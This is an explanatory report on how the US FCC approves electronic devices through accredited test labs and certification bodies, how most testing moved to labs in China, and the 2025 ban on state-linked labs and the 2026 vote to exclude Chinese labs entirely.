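# The US ban on Chinese laboratories testing electronics for the American market

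## How the United States approves electronic devices for sale

On 29 October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio, telecommunications and devices that emit radio energy, voted unanimously to stop accepting tests from laboratories in China. The ban begins in December 2028 and also covers labs in other countries that deny American labs reciprocal treatment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). In 2025, Chinese labs tested more than 82 per cent of newly approved devices, according to Neenan's *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (2026).

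These labs measure the radio energy that phones, cameras, computers and earbuds emit. Most wireless products cannot legally enter the American market without a report from a lab that the FCC accepts.

### Why devices need approval

Nearly every electronic product gives off some radio energy. Phones emit it to communicate, while laptop chargers and LED bulbs emit it as a side effect of currents switching on and off quickly inside them. If enough of that energy lands on a frequency that somebody else is using, it can drown out a call, a broadcast or an ambulance radio. Regulators call this harmful interference.

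Under section 302 of the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC may make reasonable rules about the interference that equipment can cause, and nobody may manufacture, import, sell or ship equipment that breaks those rules. The FCC applies them through a procedure called equipment authorization, which a device must pass before a company may import it into the United States or market it there.

The FCC originally used this procedure to prevent interference, but now also uses it for other purposes, which it describes in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), its April order on the testing system. Phones and other devices that people carry must stay under limits on human exposure to radio energy. Handsets must work with hearing aids and cochlear implants. Equipment on the Covered List, the FCC's list of products and services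 that it considers an unacceptable national security risk, cannot get a new approval.

Engineers at a test lab measure how much power a device transmits and on which frequencies, how much energy it emits outside the permitted band, and whether its signal drifts. For a phone, they also measure how much energy a model of the human head or body absorbs. They then compare the readings with the FCC's limits and write a report.

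The lab does not carry out a general cybersecurity inspection. It does not search the software for back doors, try to break into the device or trace where its data go. eCFR's *Application for certification* requires mostly circuit diagrams, photographs and radio measurements from applicants. Only a couple of its requirements relate to software. Makers of software-defined radios, whose transmitting behaviour depends on code, must supply extra information, and makers of certain 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment must describe how they prevent unauthorised changes to the radio's settings. This description is meant to keep the transmitter within its limits.

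The Covered List check depends on who made the equipment. The applicant signs a statement that the device is not barred and declares whether the applicant itself is on the list. A buyer can infer from an approval that the radio met its limits in the lab, but can infer very little about whether the software is safe.

### Certification and self-declaration

There are two routes to approval, and the lab's standing with the FCC matters on only one of them.

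The FCC describes certification as the most rigorous approval process, meant for the devices most likely to cause harmful interference. Devices designed to transmit radio signals generally need it, including radio remote controls, two-way vehicle radios and wireless medical monitors. The applicant must use a lab that the FCC recognises, and a separate body must review the results before the product goes on sale.

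The lighter route is the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC). It covers equipment that contains digital circuitry but no transmitter, such as computer peripherals, LED bulbs, switching power supplies and radio receivers. It also covers microwave ovens. The supplier has the product tested in a lab of its choice and declares that it complies. The supplier does not file an application, and the product is not listed in any FCC database. The product must have a responsible party in the United States, which must give the FCC a test report on request.

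Many products, including phones, tablets and notebook computers, need both certification for their radio transmitters and a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) for their digital circuitry. A supplier may also choose certification for a product that could have used SDoC.

The FCC created SDoC in *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) by merging two older self-approval procedures. In its April 2026 order, the FCC considered requiring SDoC suppliers to use accredited labs but decided against it for the time being. In July it proposed tightening the self-declaration rules, according to LexBlog's *FCC tightens rules for covered entities components* (2026). Under the April order, a supplier of LED bulbs can still use a lab without FCC recognition, but a maker of wireless earbuds cannot.

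### Who does the work

The FCC does little of the certification work itself. Congress allowed it to delegate much of it to private bodies, and a manufacturer deals mainly with two of them.

After a lab tests a device, a private body called a Telecommunication Certification Body (TCB) reviews the lab's report along with the rest of the application and decides, on the FCC's behalf, whether to grant certification. The TCB also screens out equipment on the Covered List. After approval, it must obtain and test samples of products it has certified, a task known as post-market surveillance. A TCB may review tests by a lab in the same corporate group. The FCC asked in 2025 whether to restrict such arrangements and decided in April 2026 not to do so yet.

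Accreditation bodies check that labs and TCBs are competent and that their work is consistent and impartial. They apply the international standards ISO/IEC 17025 for labs and ISO/IEC 17065 for TCBs, and reassess each lab at least every two years. They do not consider national security, so accreditation is good evidence that a lab can measure a signal properly, but it does not show who might pressure the lab's managers.

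The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology (OET) runs the programme day to day. It publishes guidance on test methods and decides which labs to recognise, meaning that the FCC accepts their work for certification. A TCB cannot certify a radio using a report from an unrecognised lab, even if the lab is accredited and measures radios well.

The system is not especially large for the number of products it handles. In its April order, the FCC counts 39 TCBs, 23 of them in the United States. The other 16 are in seven partner countries: four each in Canada and Germany, three in the United Kingdom, two in Spain, and one each in the Netherlands, Singapore and Sweden. These figures come from a database search in May 2025, so they were about a year old when the order appeared. The FCC puts the number of test labs at 603, a figure it mentions in passing while estimating the cost of some new paperwork.

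No TCB on that list is in China, because a foreign TCB must be in a country that has a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with the United States, and China has none in operation. Under an MRA, governments agree to accept the results of each other's testing bodies. In the first phase, each side accepts test data from the other's labs. In the second, each side also accepts equipment approvals, so a certification body in one country can approve products for sale in the other. The FCC takes part in eight MRAs. Six are with the European Union, the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom, Japan, Israel and Mexico, and two are regional arrangements for the Americas and the Asia-Pacific. China belongs to the Asia-Pacific grouping but has no working arrangement with the United States under it.

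The rules have been looser for labs than for TCBs. An American lab needs accreditation from one of four US bodies. A lab in an MRA country needs a designation from the authorities there, and the FCC recognises 24 accreditation bodies across 23 of those countries. Since a rule change in 2014, labs in countries without an MRA have also been able to take part, provided an accreditation body with specific FCC permission has assessed them.

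Only three organisations, all American, hold that permission: the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, the ANSI National Accreditation Board and the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. All three may accredit labs in China, India, the Philippines and Thailand, and two may also accredit labs in Indonesia, Russia and Ukraine. Every lab in China with FCC recognition has therefore passed an assessment by an American organisation, and a TCB in the United States or a partner country has had to review its reports before any product could go on sale.

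When test methods for a technology are still immature, the TCB cannot decide alone. The FCC requires an extra staff review called Pre-Approval Guidance (PAG), and OET publishes a list of the categories that need it. The TCB reviews the application first, identifies the points on which it needs guidance, and sends the application to the FCC, along with sample devices if the staff want them. FCC engineers may then question the test results or ask for more testing.

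It is unclear how long PAG takes. The FCC gives a typical range of two to six weeks in one part of the April order but says in another that the queue can last several months. The FCC also gives different workload figures for 2025, with 1,202 "PAG list items" in one place and about 3,369 PAG applications in another, and does not explain the difference. The same order created a faster queue for devices tested in the United States and in countries with reciprocal agreements.

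### From a Shenzhen prototype to an American shop

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designed a pair of wireless earbuds and wanted to sell them in the United States under the rules in force before the ban. The earbuds would need certification because they contain a Bluetooth transmitter. A charging case with no radio could normally go through SDoC.

The company first sends pre-production samples to a recognised lab, which may be nearby. The company's engineers usually load special software that makes the radio transmit continuously at full power on a chosen channel, because ordinary Bluetooth hops between channels too quickly for some measurements. They may also supply a second sample with a cable connection in place of the antenna. At this point the product may be unknown to anyone else outside the company and its suppliers, but the lab's staff can open it, photograph the circuit boards and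 see which chips it uses.

The lab then measures the transmitter's output power and channel width, and checks for leakage at the edges of the 2.4 GHz band that Bluetooth shares with Wi-Fi. It also looks for stray signals at much higher frequencies, up to about 25 GHz. Earbuds are weak transmitters, so a calculation is often enough to show that they meet the limits on human exposure to radio waves. The rules on hearing-aid compatibility apply to phone handsets, not to earbuds.

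Testing can be quick. SGS's *Test Report* (2024) on Bluetooth earphones for the American company HP records that the Shenzhen branch of SGS-CSTC, part of the Swiss testing group SGS, received the product on 10 January 2024, tested it between 12 and 24 January, and issued the 77-page report on 26 January. In October 2024, the same branch took nine days from receipt to report for LG's xboom Buds, made at a factory in nearby Dongguan, according to the test report by SGS (2024). Two cases are too few to establish an average, but they show that foreign brands, as well as Chinese ones, have used labs close to the factory.

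The report must identify the device and the test procedure, give the date and place of the measurements, and include sample calculations and pictures of the test set-up. Once it has a passing report, the Shenzhen company can apply by following the steps in the FCC's *Approval Guide*. It obtains a ten-digit FCC registration number and, if this is its first application, a grantee code that identifies it in all later filings. It then sends the application to a TCB, which could be in California or Germany but not in Shenzhen.

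The company submits the most sensitive paperwork at this stage. Besides the test report, the eCFR text requires a schematic of the transmitter, a block diagram showing the frequency of every oscillator, a description of how the circuits work, and photographs of the inside and outside. The company must also name an agent in the United States who can accept legal papers for it. The TCB sees all of this, and so does the FCC, because the TCB must send it the material behind its decision.

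Whether the lab sees the schematic depends on how the company arranges the job. The lab needs only a working sample and enough technical information to test it, but manufacturers commonly authorise a lab or a consultant to assemble the application, and whoever does so also handles the design documents. The FCC describes labs in general as having "privileged and early access to confidential information about new products". All labs have such access to the physical device, but only some see the full design file.

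If the TCB is satisfied, it uploads the file to the FCC's database and issues the grant there. The earbuds now have an FCC ID, which consists of the grantee code and a product code that the company chooses. For example, HP's earphones have the ID AL8-VF2R, where AL8 is the grantee code.

The grant also makes part of the file public. The test report normally appears immediately. Photographs and the user manual would reveal an unreleased product, so the company can request short-term confidentiality for them. Under the FCC's *Short-Term Confidentiality Policy* (2018), such material stays confidential until marketing begins, when it must be released. Schematics, block diagrams and descriptions of how the circuits operate can stay confidential indefinitely. In one filing, a company called FCL Tech requested indefinite confidentiality for these documents and confidentiality only until 15 January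 2018 for others.

An exhibit list on fcc.report, a website that republishes FCC filings, shows the same pattern in another case. The test reports became public on 3 January 2024 and the photographs on 2 July, while the schematics, block diagram and parts list have no release date. Keeping exhibits such as the external photographs secret permanently is much harder. The FCC's *Equipment Authorization Administrative Issues* (2016), a set of training slides for TCBs, treats this as an exceptional request that needs PAG.

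These rules cover only what the FCC publishes, so the people who test a device can still see its design. Inside the lab, protection depends on the contract with the client and the confidentiality requirements in ISO/IEC 17025. In April 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how well that standard and the agency's own rules prevent theft.

Once it has the grant, the company can label the earbuds, ship them to the United States and start selling them. Online shoppers should increasingly see the FCC ID, because LexBlog reported that an order the FCC adopted in July 2026 requires e-commerce platforms to list it for certified devices. The TCB may later call in the earbuds for a surveillance test. The April order refers to a sampling rate of five per cent of a TCB's grants in a calendar year, so some TCBs are unsure in December whether they have tested enough.

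A company may need the lab again after its device is approved. Some design changes need no new filing, but others require new measurements and another review by the TCB, so a manufacturer that often revises its products will want a lab it can reach easily.

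## How most testing moved to China, 1998 to 2024

Until the late 1990s, manufacturers or private labs took the measurements for new radio products, much as now, but FCC staff reviewed the applications and granted approval. In December 1998, the FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1998) created the TCBs, private bodies that could review applications and grant approval themselves.

### Private approval and the first recognition agreements

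The FCC expected the TCBs to be quicker than its own staff, because manufacturers could choose between them and would favour the fast ones. The TCBs took over reviewing routine applications, issuing grants and approving later changes to a product. They also had to audit products already on sale, and they could set their own fees. The FCC remained responsible for enforcement, for waiving rules and for devices so new that no rule clearly covered them. A TCB could withdraw its own grant within 30 days to correct an administrative error, but after that only the FCC could revoke it.

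The FCC promised that, with fewer applications to process, it would "redirect resources toward enforcement of the rules". Another decision that year moved many devices to self-approval, and the FCC expected it to cut applications by about half. In April 2026 the agency quoted its promise in support of tougher enforcement, but did not say how many staff it had moved.

In its 1998 order, officially summarized in *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Process* (1999), the FCC declined to require accreditation for labs whose reports went to a TCB. The TCB could use "any reasonable means" to satisfy itself that a lab was competent. Most of the 36 parties that commented supported the plan. The telephone company Bell Atlantic worried that foreign bodies might be partial when approving equipment, but its concern did not extend to the labs that tested it.

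The FCC did insist on reciprocity for approvals. The United States and the European Community had signed a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) in May 1998, and it took effect that December. The FCC ruled that no body in a European country could approve products for the United States until that country gave American bodies the same right.

Asia-Pacific governments agreed on a regional mutual recognition arrangement in May 1998, and governments in the Americas agreed on theirs in 1999. The United States then signed mutual recognition agreements with the European Free Trade Association in 2005, Japan in 2007, Mexico in 2011, Israel in 2012 and the United Kingdom in 2019. It never put one into operation with China.

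### The 2014 order

By 2014 a manufacturer's choice of lab depended on the type of device. Some certified equipment had to go to a lab that was either accredited or "2.948-listed", named after the section of the FCC's rules that created the list. To join the list, a lab sent the FCC a description of its location, test site and measuring equipment. Accreditation was much more demanding and required site visits, a review of the lab's documents and regular reassessment.

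The FCC (2014) abolished the list in an order it adopted on 17 December 2014, which took effect in July 2015. The table shows the change. A Declaration of Conformity was one of two self-approval procedures that the FCC later merged into SDoC.

| Equipment | Labs allowed before July 2015 | Labs allowed under the 2014 order |
|---|---|---|
| Certified unlicensed transmitters (such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth) and industrial, scientific and medical equipment | Accredited or 2.948-listed | Accredited only, after a transition |
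| Other certified equipment, such as transmitters for licensed radio services | Any capable facility | Accredited only, after a transition |
| Equipment under a Declaration of Conformity, such as personal computers | Accredited only | Accredited only, until the FCC dropped this in 2017 |

The FCC's reasons were technical. TCBs were about to handle every certification, devices were becoming more complicated, and the agency wanted more confidence in the measurements. TCBs already approved more than 98 per cent of certified equipment, according to the FCC's published summary, so little changed when the agency stopped issuing its own approvals.

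IBM, HP and the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) were among those who supported accreditation for all certification testing. The testing company dB Technology objected that accreditation would burden small labs and that nobody had linked unaccredited labs to faulty equipment. The FCC found little evidence of a serious burden, but its own experience partly supported the second objection. When OET investigated products that had failed after approval, it typically found that the manufacturer had since changed something, such as the supplier of a part.

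Labs in countries without an MRA were a harder problem because the existing rules allowed the FCC to accept accredited labs there but gave no procedure for doing so. Those labs would need a procedure once the list closed. The FCC therefore set criteria for accreditation bodies, including peer review and experience with radio labs, and left OET to judge each applicant. It said it wanted to soften the effect of closing the list while keeping the quality of testing high.

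A slight majority of commenters opposed accepting labs in countries without an MRA. A2LA and the American Council of Independent Laboratories, a trade body for labs, generally opposed the FCC's proposals. The testing company Northwest EMC opposed them in part. According to the FCC's *Report and Order*, it wanted the new procedure for accreditation bodies to apply only in MRA countries. HP and the TCB Council, which represents the certification bodies, gave qualified support. The FCC decided to accept labs in countries without an MRA. In explaining its decision, it discussed the competence of labs and hardly mentioned trade or national security.

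Manufacturers soon complained that the new route was unusable in practice. Motorola asked the FCC to explain how labs in countries without an MRA could become accredited, and then to allow at least two more years, according to CommLawBlog's *Equipment Certification Re-vamp Update* (2015). The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade group, made a similar request. Without a change, the old listings would have lapsed by July 2016.

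The FCC gave way on most of this in *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment and Approval of Terminal Equipment by Telecommunications* (2016). It told OET to publish the missing guidance and extended the old listings to July 2017. But it refused to let a recognised lab in an MRA country vouch for its subsidiary in a non-MRA country, an arrangement that would have suited testing groups with branches in China.

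A2LA had opposed the proposals in 2014 but now applied for permission to accredit labs in China, India and four other countries. Interference Technology's *A2LA Pursuing FCC Recognition to Accredit Test Firms in Non-MRA Countries* described OET's guidance as the first procedure for labs in countries without a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) to gain accredited status with the FCC.

### Did the FCC once keep testing to partner countries?

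In 2026 the FCC presented its plan to exclude labs in China as a return to an older policy. In a release of 8 April, the FCC (2026) said that "for decades" it had allowed testing and certification only in the United States and countries with a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), until the Obama administration abandoned reciprocity in 2015 and let both happen anywhere in the world. On 30 April the FCC (2026) repeated the claim but softened "for decades" to "until 2015". *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), the order the FCC adopted that day, claimed only that the agency had not recognised labs from non-MRA countries before its 2014 action.

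The claim is wrong about where testing could take place. Before 2015, an unaccredited lab could test Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices for certification if the FCC had listed it, and the 2014 order describes no requirement that a listed lab be in an MRA country. Any capable facility could test licensed transmitters.

The 2016 decision is the best evidence that labs outside the partner countries used these routes. The FCC extended the deadline mainly for labs on the old list, and acknowledged that many labs, including some in countries without an MRA, could not become accredited in time. Labs in those countries would not have needed an extension if the FCC had never accepted their reports. The new policy could not have brought them onto the list, because the FCC closed it to new labs on 13 July 2015, the day the 2014 order took effect.

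The FCC's 2016 summary does not name China, but lawyers who followed the case did, in CommLawBlog's *Action paves way for continued equipment approvals in China, elsewhere* (2016). The word "continued" implies that approvals based on work in China were already happening, so listed labs there were very likely testing for certification before 2015.

The claim is closer to the truth for accredited labs. The FCC had no working procedure for accepting accredited labs in countries without a mutual recognition agreement, so a lab in China would have struggled to test personal computers under a Declaration of Conformity. But the FCC removed that obstacle in 2017, during the first Trump administration, when it concluded that such products no longer needed an accredited lab.

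A foreign TCB has always had to be in an MRA country, so the April release is also wrong that certification spread "anywhere in the world". Its "decades" is an exaggeration, because the MRA with Europe came into force less than 17 years before the 2014 order did.

People in the industry saw the 2014 order as a threat to labs in China, at least at first. When the FCC granted the extension, TIA recalled an earlier announcement that the agency would stop accepting tests from non-MRA countries in July 2016. *Something Funny Happened on the Way to an MRA*, published by In Compliance Magazine, criticized the extension. It argued that the deadline had been pushing China and Brazil to negotiate, and that the FCC threw away this leverage by giving their labs a route to recognition without an MRA. If the United States gave up on reciprocity in testing at a particular moment, 2016 fits better than 2015.

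The FCC's rules remained unclear on whether labs in countries without an MRA could qualify. One rule requires a foreign lab to name the MRA under which it is accredited, while another accepts accreditation in countries that have no MRA. By the time the agency admitted in April 2026 that its rules were ambiguous, OET had recognised hundreds of labs in such countries.

### Why testing gathered near the factories

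The rules allowed manufacturers to test in China, and they had practical reasons to do so. The prototype, the engineers who understand it and the factory that will build it are often all in one place. If that place is Shenzhen, a lab there is the most convenient, and it can send its test report to a TCB anywhere.

A lab's distance from the manufacturer matters most when a device fails a test. One company told the FCC in 1998 that manufacturers often apply for approval while a product is still in development, and that a sample often needs modification before it complies. An engineer near the lab can change a filter or a shield and bring the sample back the same day. Sending it back to a lab in California would mean another parcel, more customs paperwork and perhaps a week's delay. The FCC also requires the finished product to include any modification made during testing, so the lab has to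 report its findings to the factory quickly.

China's own rules probably also drew testing there. According to In Compliance Magazine, China required telecommunications and computing products for its domestic market to be tested inside the country. A company selling the same phone in China and the United States therefore needed a Chinese lab, and could save time by having it do the American tests as well. The requirement gave Chinese labs a steady supply of work that American labs could not compete for.

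Price is harder to document because good comparisons of fees are lacking. The magazine wrote that Chinese companies could run "very competitive" labs even on American soil, which suggests that their advantage went beyond location. Lower wages and a high volume of similar products would help keep fees down.

By 2024 few devices for the American market were tested in the United States. The FCC reports that American labs tested 3.6 per cent of the devices that received FCC IDs that year, and labs in countries with mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) tested 12.5 per cent. Labs in the rest of the world tested the other 84 per cent or so. In 2025, according to the FCC, labs in China alone tested more than 82 per cent.

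The 2024 figures should be treated with some caution. The FCC took them from a comment by Sporton, a testing company that wanted incentives for using labs in the United States and allied countries, and did not explain how Sporton had counted. But they are consistent with the FCC's own statement that more than 75 per cent of testing took place in countries without reciprocal commitments.

How fast China's share grew is much less clear. The two April releases attribute the growth to a change in 2015 but give no share for any earlier year, so they cannot show how much testing had already moved by then. The hundreds of recognised labs in non-MRA countries suggest that the industry became large, but their number is weak evidence of how many devices each one tests.

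Testing of newer technology seems to have moved to China less. In the larger of its two counts of PAG applications for 2025, the FCC attributes 579 to American labs and TCBs and about 1,442 to labs in other reciprocal economies, together 60 per cent of the total. The FCC's wording is loose, so some of the 579 devices may have had only their TCB, and not their lab, in the United States. Still, 60 per cent is far above the 16 per cent for all devices, which suggests that China's share of testing is largest for ordinary products with settled test methods.

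### How national security reached the labs

For most of this period the FCC treated labs as technical contractors and judged them on their measurements. That began to change when Congress took up the security of the equipment. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 led to the Covered List and stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment on the list. Listed companies, such as Huawei and ZTE, could still get new devices approved and sell them to other buyers.

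The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 closed that gap by directing the FCC to stop approving equipment on the list. The FCC adopted the rules in November 2022, and from then on private bodies applied a national security rule on the government's behalf.

A company whose own equipment could not get approval might still own a lab that tested other companies' products. In May 2024 the FCC proposed rules to keep foreign adversaries and other untrustworthy owners out of both labs and TCBs. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) later explained that these organisations receive and hold sensitive information about communications equipment. The 2024 proposal was mainly about who controlled a lab, so it threatened an independent lab in Shenzhen less than a Huawei-owned lab in any country.

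Later in 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum civil penalty against Eken Group, a Chinese maker of video doorbells, for falsely certifying, in its own signed statements, that its applications for equipment authorization were true. An applicant can break the FCC's rules without intending to deceive if it makes a false written statement with no reasonable basis.

A penalty is of little use if the FCC cannot deliver the papers to the company. In the Eken notice, the agency described earlier cases in which it had fined foreign companies over equipment authorization but could not serve them promptly under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending legal documents abroad. Applicants must now name an American agent, but this helps only if the agent is real and reachable.

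The FCC has since cited the case in arguing that foreign labs, too, can escape American law. But the accused company was Eken, the manufacturer, and the FCC's 2026 account of the case does not accuse the lab that tested the doorbells. The FCC would have had to serve its papers on a company in China even if Eken had used an American lab.

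## The 2025 ban on labs tied to the Chinese state

On 22 May 2025 the FCC adopted a tougher version of its 2024 proposal. The agency would no longer recognise any lab, TCB or accreditation body, in any country, that was owned or controlled by a company or government on one of several US national security lists. The vote was unanimous, according to Communications Daily's *Bad Labs and Other Items Cleared by FCC in Unanimous Votes* (2025). FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the targets "bad labs", and the agency has used the name since.

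Carr's main example was Huawei, which kept its own test lab in the programme until the FCC acted against it in April 2024. The 2024 proposal would have excluded such a lab, but the final order also excluded labs that belong to the Chinese government.

### Who counts as a prohibited entity

The FCC relied on other agencies and Congress to decide which owners were dangerous. A prohibited entity is any company, person or government that appears on one of these lists:

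- the FCC's own Covered List;
- the Commerce Department's Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology, and its Military End-User List;
- the Department of Homeland Security's list of companies involved in forced labour in Xinjiang;
- a short list in a 2022 defence law, which names the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC;
- the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies and a nearly identical Treasury list;
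- the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, which consisted of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

The foreign adversary list matters most for labs in China because it makes the Chinese government itself a prohibited entity. A lab that the government owns is therefore barred even if no company in the chain of ownership is on any other list.

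Some of the lists fit the ban's purpose better than others. For the Entity List, the FCC reasonably argued that a company barred from receiving sensitive American technology after it goes on sale should not handle it before then either. The forced-labour list has much less to do with radio testing. The FCC included it on the grounds that companies whose goods cannot enter the United States should not help decide which other goods can.

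The Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association, a Chinese industry body, objected that US agencies had drawn up the lists for different purposes and that no security incident had ever arisen from a lab. The FCC replied that the new rules were a precaution against a growing risk.

### The 10 per cent threshold

A lab is banned if a prohibited entity holds at least 10 per cent of its shares or votes, directly or through other companies. It can also be banned if a prohibited entity has a smaller stake, or none, but has the power to decide important matters such as the lab's budget, senior appointments or handling of confidential information, even if the entity has never used that power. The ban also covers labs that act as a prohibited entity's agent, get most of their funding from one, or belong to a government hierarchy, including a regional or city government.

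The FCC defended the 10 per cent ownership threshold by pointing to its own licensing rules and to tax, banking and investment law. But in most of those examples a 10 per cent stake only has to be disclosed or reported to a regulator, whereas here it disqualifies the lab. TIC Council Americas, which represents testing companies, suggested requiring disclosure at 10 per cent instead of automatically excluding the lab. The FCC refused, partly because it would then have had to investigate owners one at a time.

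The Telecommunications Industry Association wanted the FCC to begin with labs and telecommunication certification bodies (TCBs) that companies on the Covered List owned outright. The agency answered that the ban would then not cover a TCB that was 99.99 per cent owned by such companies.

Labs must also report every owner with a stake of 5 per cent or more, whether or not the owner is on a list, and the FCC publishes the information. The lower threshold is meant to reveal small shareholders with extra voting rights. It also helps address a concern that staff of a government security committee had raised in an earlier case, that several foreign investors with 9 per cent each could together control a company without any of them reaching 10 per cent.

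Each lab must certify that no prohibited entity owns or controls it, and must also list its owners. The certification is due within 30 days after the filing rules take effect and the list within 90 days, and the lab must update both within 30 days of a relevant change. In a notice about the new rules, the FCC reminded labs that a missing or false filing is enough to lose recognition. Accreditation bodies pass on a lab's certification without having to investigate its owners, but they may have to answer for facts they should reasonably have known.

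The FCC estimated that this paperwork would cost up to $768,768 a year in total for 706 labs, TCBs and accreditation bodies and the 11 companies named on the Covered List, or about $1,056 for a typical lab. The estimate excludes manufacturers' costs of finding another lab. INCOMPAS, a trade association, had asked for a longer transition to give companies time to switch labs, but the FCC considered such worries speculative.

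The ban took effect on 8 September 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, but the FCC delayed the provisions on certifications and ownership reports indefinitely. The FCC could therefore remove a lab because of its owner before receiving a complete set of ownership reports. In April 2026, it changed the reporting timetable for publicly traded companies after a petition from the electronics maker Garmin.

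### The effect on self-declared products

The FCC extended the ban to products authorised through a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC). A maker of LED bulbs, for example, does not need a recognised lab but cannot use any lab that a prohibited entity owns or controls. The supplier must also keep a signed statement that no such entity owned or controlled its lab on the day the product was tested, although the FCC delayed this requirement along with the other paperwork.

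The order is inconsistent about the ownership threshold for that statement. In its explanation, the FCC describes a record stating that no prohibited entity holds 5 per cent or more of the lab, but the rule that binds suppliers uses the general definition, which sets the limit at 10 per cent.

The Telecommunications Industry Association saw no evidence that anyone had abused the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity process. The FCC said it did not need specific evidence, and that it had less information about products authorized this way than about certified ones. That lack of information is a fair reason for concern, but it also makes the ban hard to enforce, because the agency will usually learn which lab a supplier used only if it asks.

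### A lab that fails and a lab that passes

China Telecommunication Technology Labs (CTTL) clearly falls under the ban. It tested phones and other wireless products, including a device from the Chinese electronics maker TCL certified on 14 May 2025, eight days before the FCC's vote. CTTL's recognition was due to last until July 2026, according to the FCC's notice to the lab.

The FCC traced control of CTTL to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is under the State Council, China's cabinet. The Chinese government is on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, so the ban applies to CTTL. The FCC did not have to find a fault in any of CTTL's measurements.

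Suppose three private founders own a lab in Shenzhen, with stakes of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. None of them is on a list or acts for the state, and the lab's income comes from customer fees. The lab passes even though its founders live in China and must obey Chinese law, but it must report all three because each owns more than 5 per cent.

Whether a joint venture is disqualified depends on the Chinese state-owned partner's stake and its control over the lab. If a European testing group owns 85 per cent of a lab and a Chinese state-owned company owns 15 per cent, the lab is disqualified even if the European group runs it. If the state-owned company cuts its stake to 9 per cent, the stake no longer disqualifies the lab, but the lab must report it. The lab would still be disqualified if the partners' contract let the state-owned company appoint the lab's director.

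### Removals from September 2025

On 8 September, the day the ban took effect, the FCC (2025) announced that it had started proceedings against seven labs that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. Recognition of four other such labs had expired since the May vote.

Under the new procedure, OET sends a lab a letter and gives it 30 days to explain itself or correct the problem. A2LA had asked for lighter penalties in some cases and for labs to have a chance to fix their ownership before the FCC withdrew recognition. In principle a lab can use the 30 days to change its ownership, but few could restructure a joint venture with a state-owned partner so quickly.

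Later in September OET refused applications from four more labs. The FCC described each as a state-owned enterprise under the commission that supervises China's state companies, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Expands Deauthorization of State-Linked Testing Laboratories*. Lokmat Times' *US cracks down on Chinese labs amid spy equipment fears* (2025) named one of them, CCIC-CSA International Certification in Guangdong. The law firm Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs* (2025) put the total for the month at 15.

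Five of the first seven labs asked the FCC to reconsider, and one argued that a German firm controlled it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025). That lab was very probably TÜV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), named after the German testing company TÜV Rheinland and CCIC, a Chinese state-owned inspection group. German control would not have been enough, because a state-owned partner with a 10 per cent stake disqualifies a lab no matter who owns the rest.

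In February 2026 the FCC withdrew recognition from six labs, including the Ningbo joint venture. The others were CTTL, the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications Technology, CQC Internet of Vehicles Technical Service, and two labs of CVC Testing Technology.

By the end of April the FCC had a longer list of labs whose recognition it had withdrawn, refused or not renewed. It includes UL-CCIC, whose name combines CCIC with UL, an American safety-testing company. Some others appear from their names to be public bodies, such as State Radio Monitoring Center Testing and the Shanghai Institute of Measurement and Testing. The list also includes a reliability lab of New H3C Technologies, which makes network equipment. The Ningbo lab is the only entry with TÜV Rheinland's name, and UL-CCIC is the only one with UL's, so the FCC had not excluded either company as a whole.

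### How many labs lost recognition

The FCC's figures do not agree with one another, even within its April 2026 order.

| Figure | Where the FCC gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Main text of the April order, with an explanation in a footnote | The 15 labs of September 2025 plus "six additional labs" in February 2026 |
| "over sixteen" | Another footnote in the same order | Labs removed since 8 September 2025 as arms or property of the Chinese government |
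| 23 | Background section of the order, with a list of names | Labs whose recognition the FCC withdrew, refused or did not renew |

The figure of 21 is too high because it counts some labs twice. CTTL received its notice on 8 September 2025, and Converge Digest's *FCC Targets Chinese-Controlled “Bad Labs” in First Enforcement Action* names the Chongqing and CQC labs among the seven that received notices that day. The FCC therefore counted at least three of the six February labs both when it began proceedings and when it finished them, and it probably did the same with all six. The two rounds covered between 15 and 18 different labs.

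The list of 23 is a better guide because it also includes labs that dropped out without a public announcement. An FCC (2026) news release of 30 April gives the same total. However, KSIGN (Guangdong) Testing appears twice, so the list has only 22 different names. The second entry may be a mistake, or KSIGN may have had two separate recognitions. "Over sixteen" is consistent with either number, and is either an older figure or a narrower one.

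The best count for the end of April 2026 is therefore 22 named labs, or 23 if KSIGN had two. Press reports have mentioned several dozen, but the April list does not support that number.

A later total could be higher, because the FCC kept acting against labs, and not only over their ownership. In 2026, it found that 33 FCC IDs had apparently relied on identical test reports from the lab SLG-CPC, often for completely different products. The lab admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed poor internal review. Falsified reports are much more direct evidence of bad testing than a state shareholder, but the ownership test would have caught SLG-CPC only if it also had a prohibited owner.

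### Why most labs in China stayed

In April 2025 the FCC recognised 171 labs in China. Even if all 22 named labs were among them, the ban removed only about 13 per cent. The FCC had predicted in the May order that the "vast majority" of labs, TCBs and accreditation bodies would keep their recognition.

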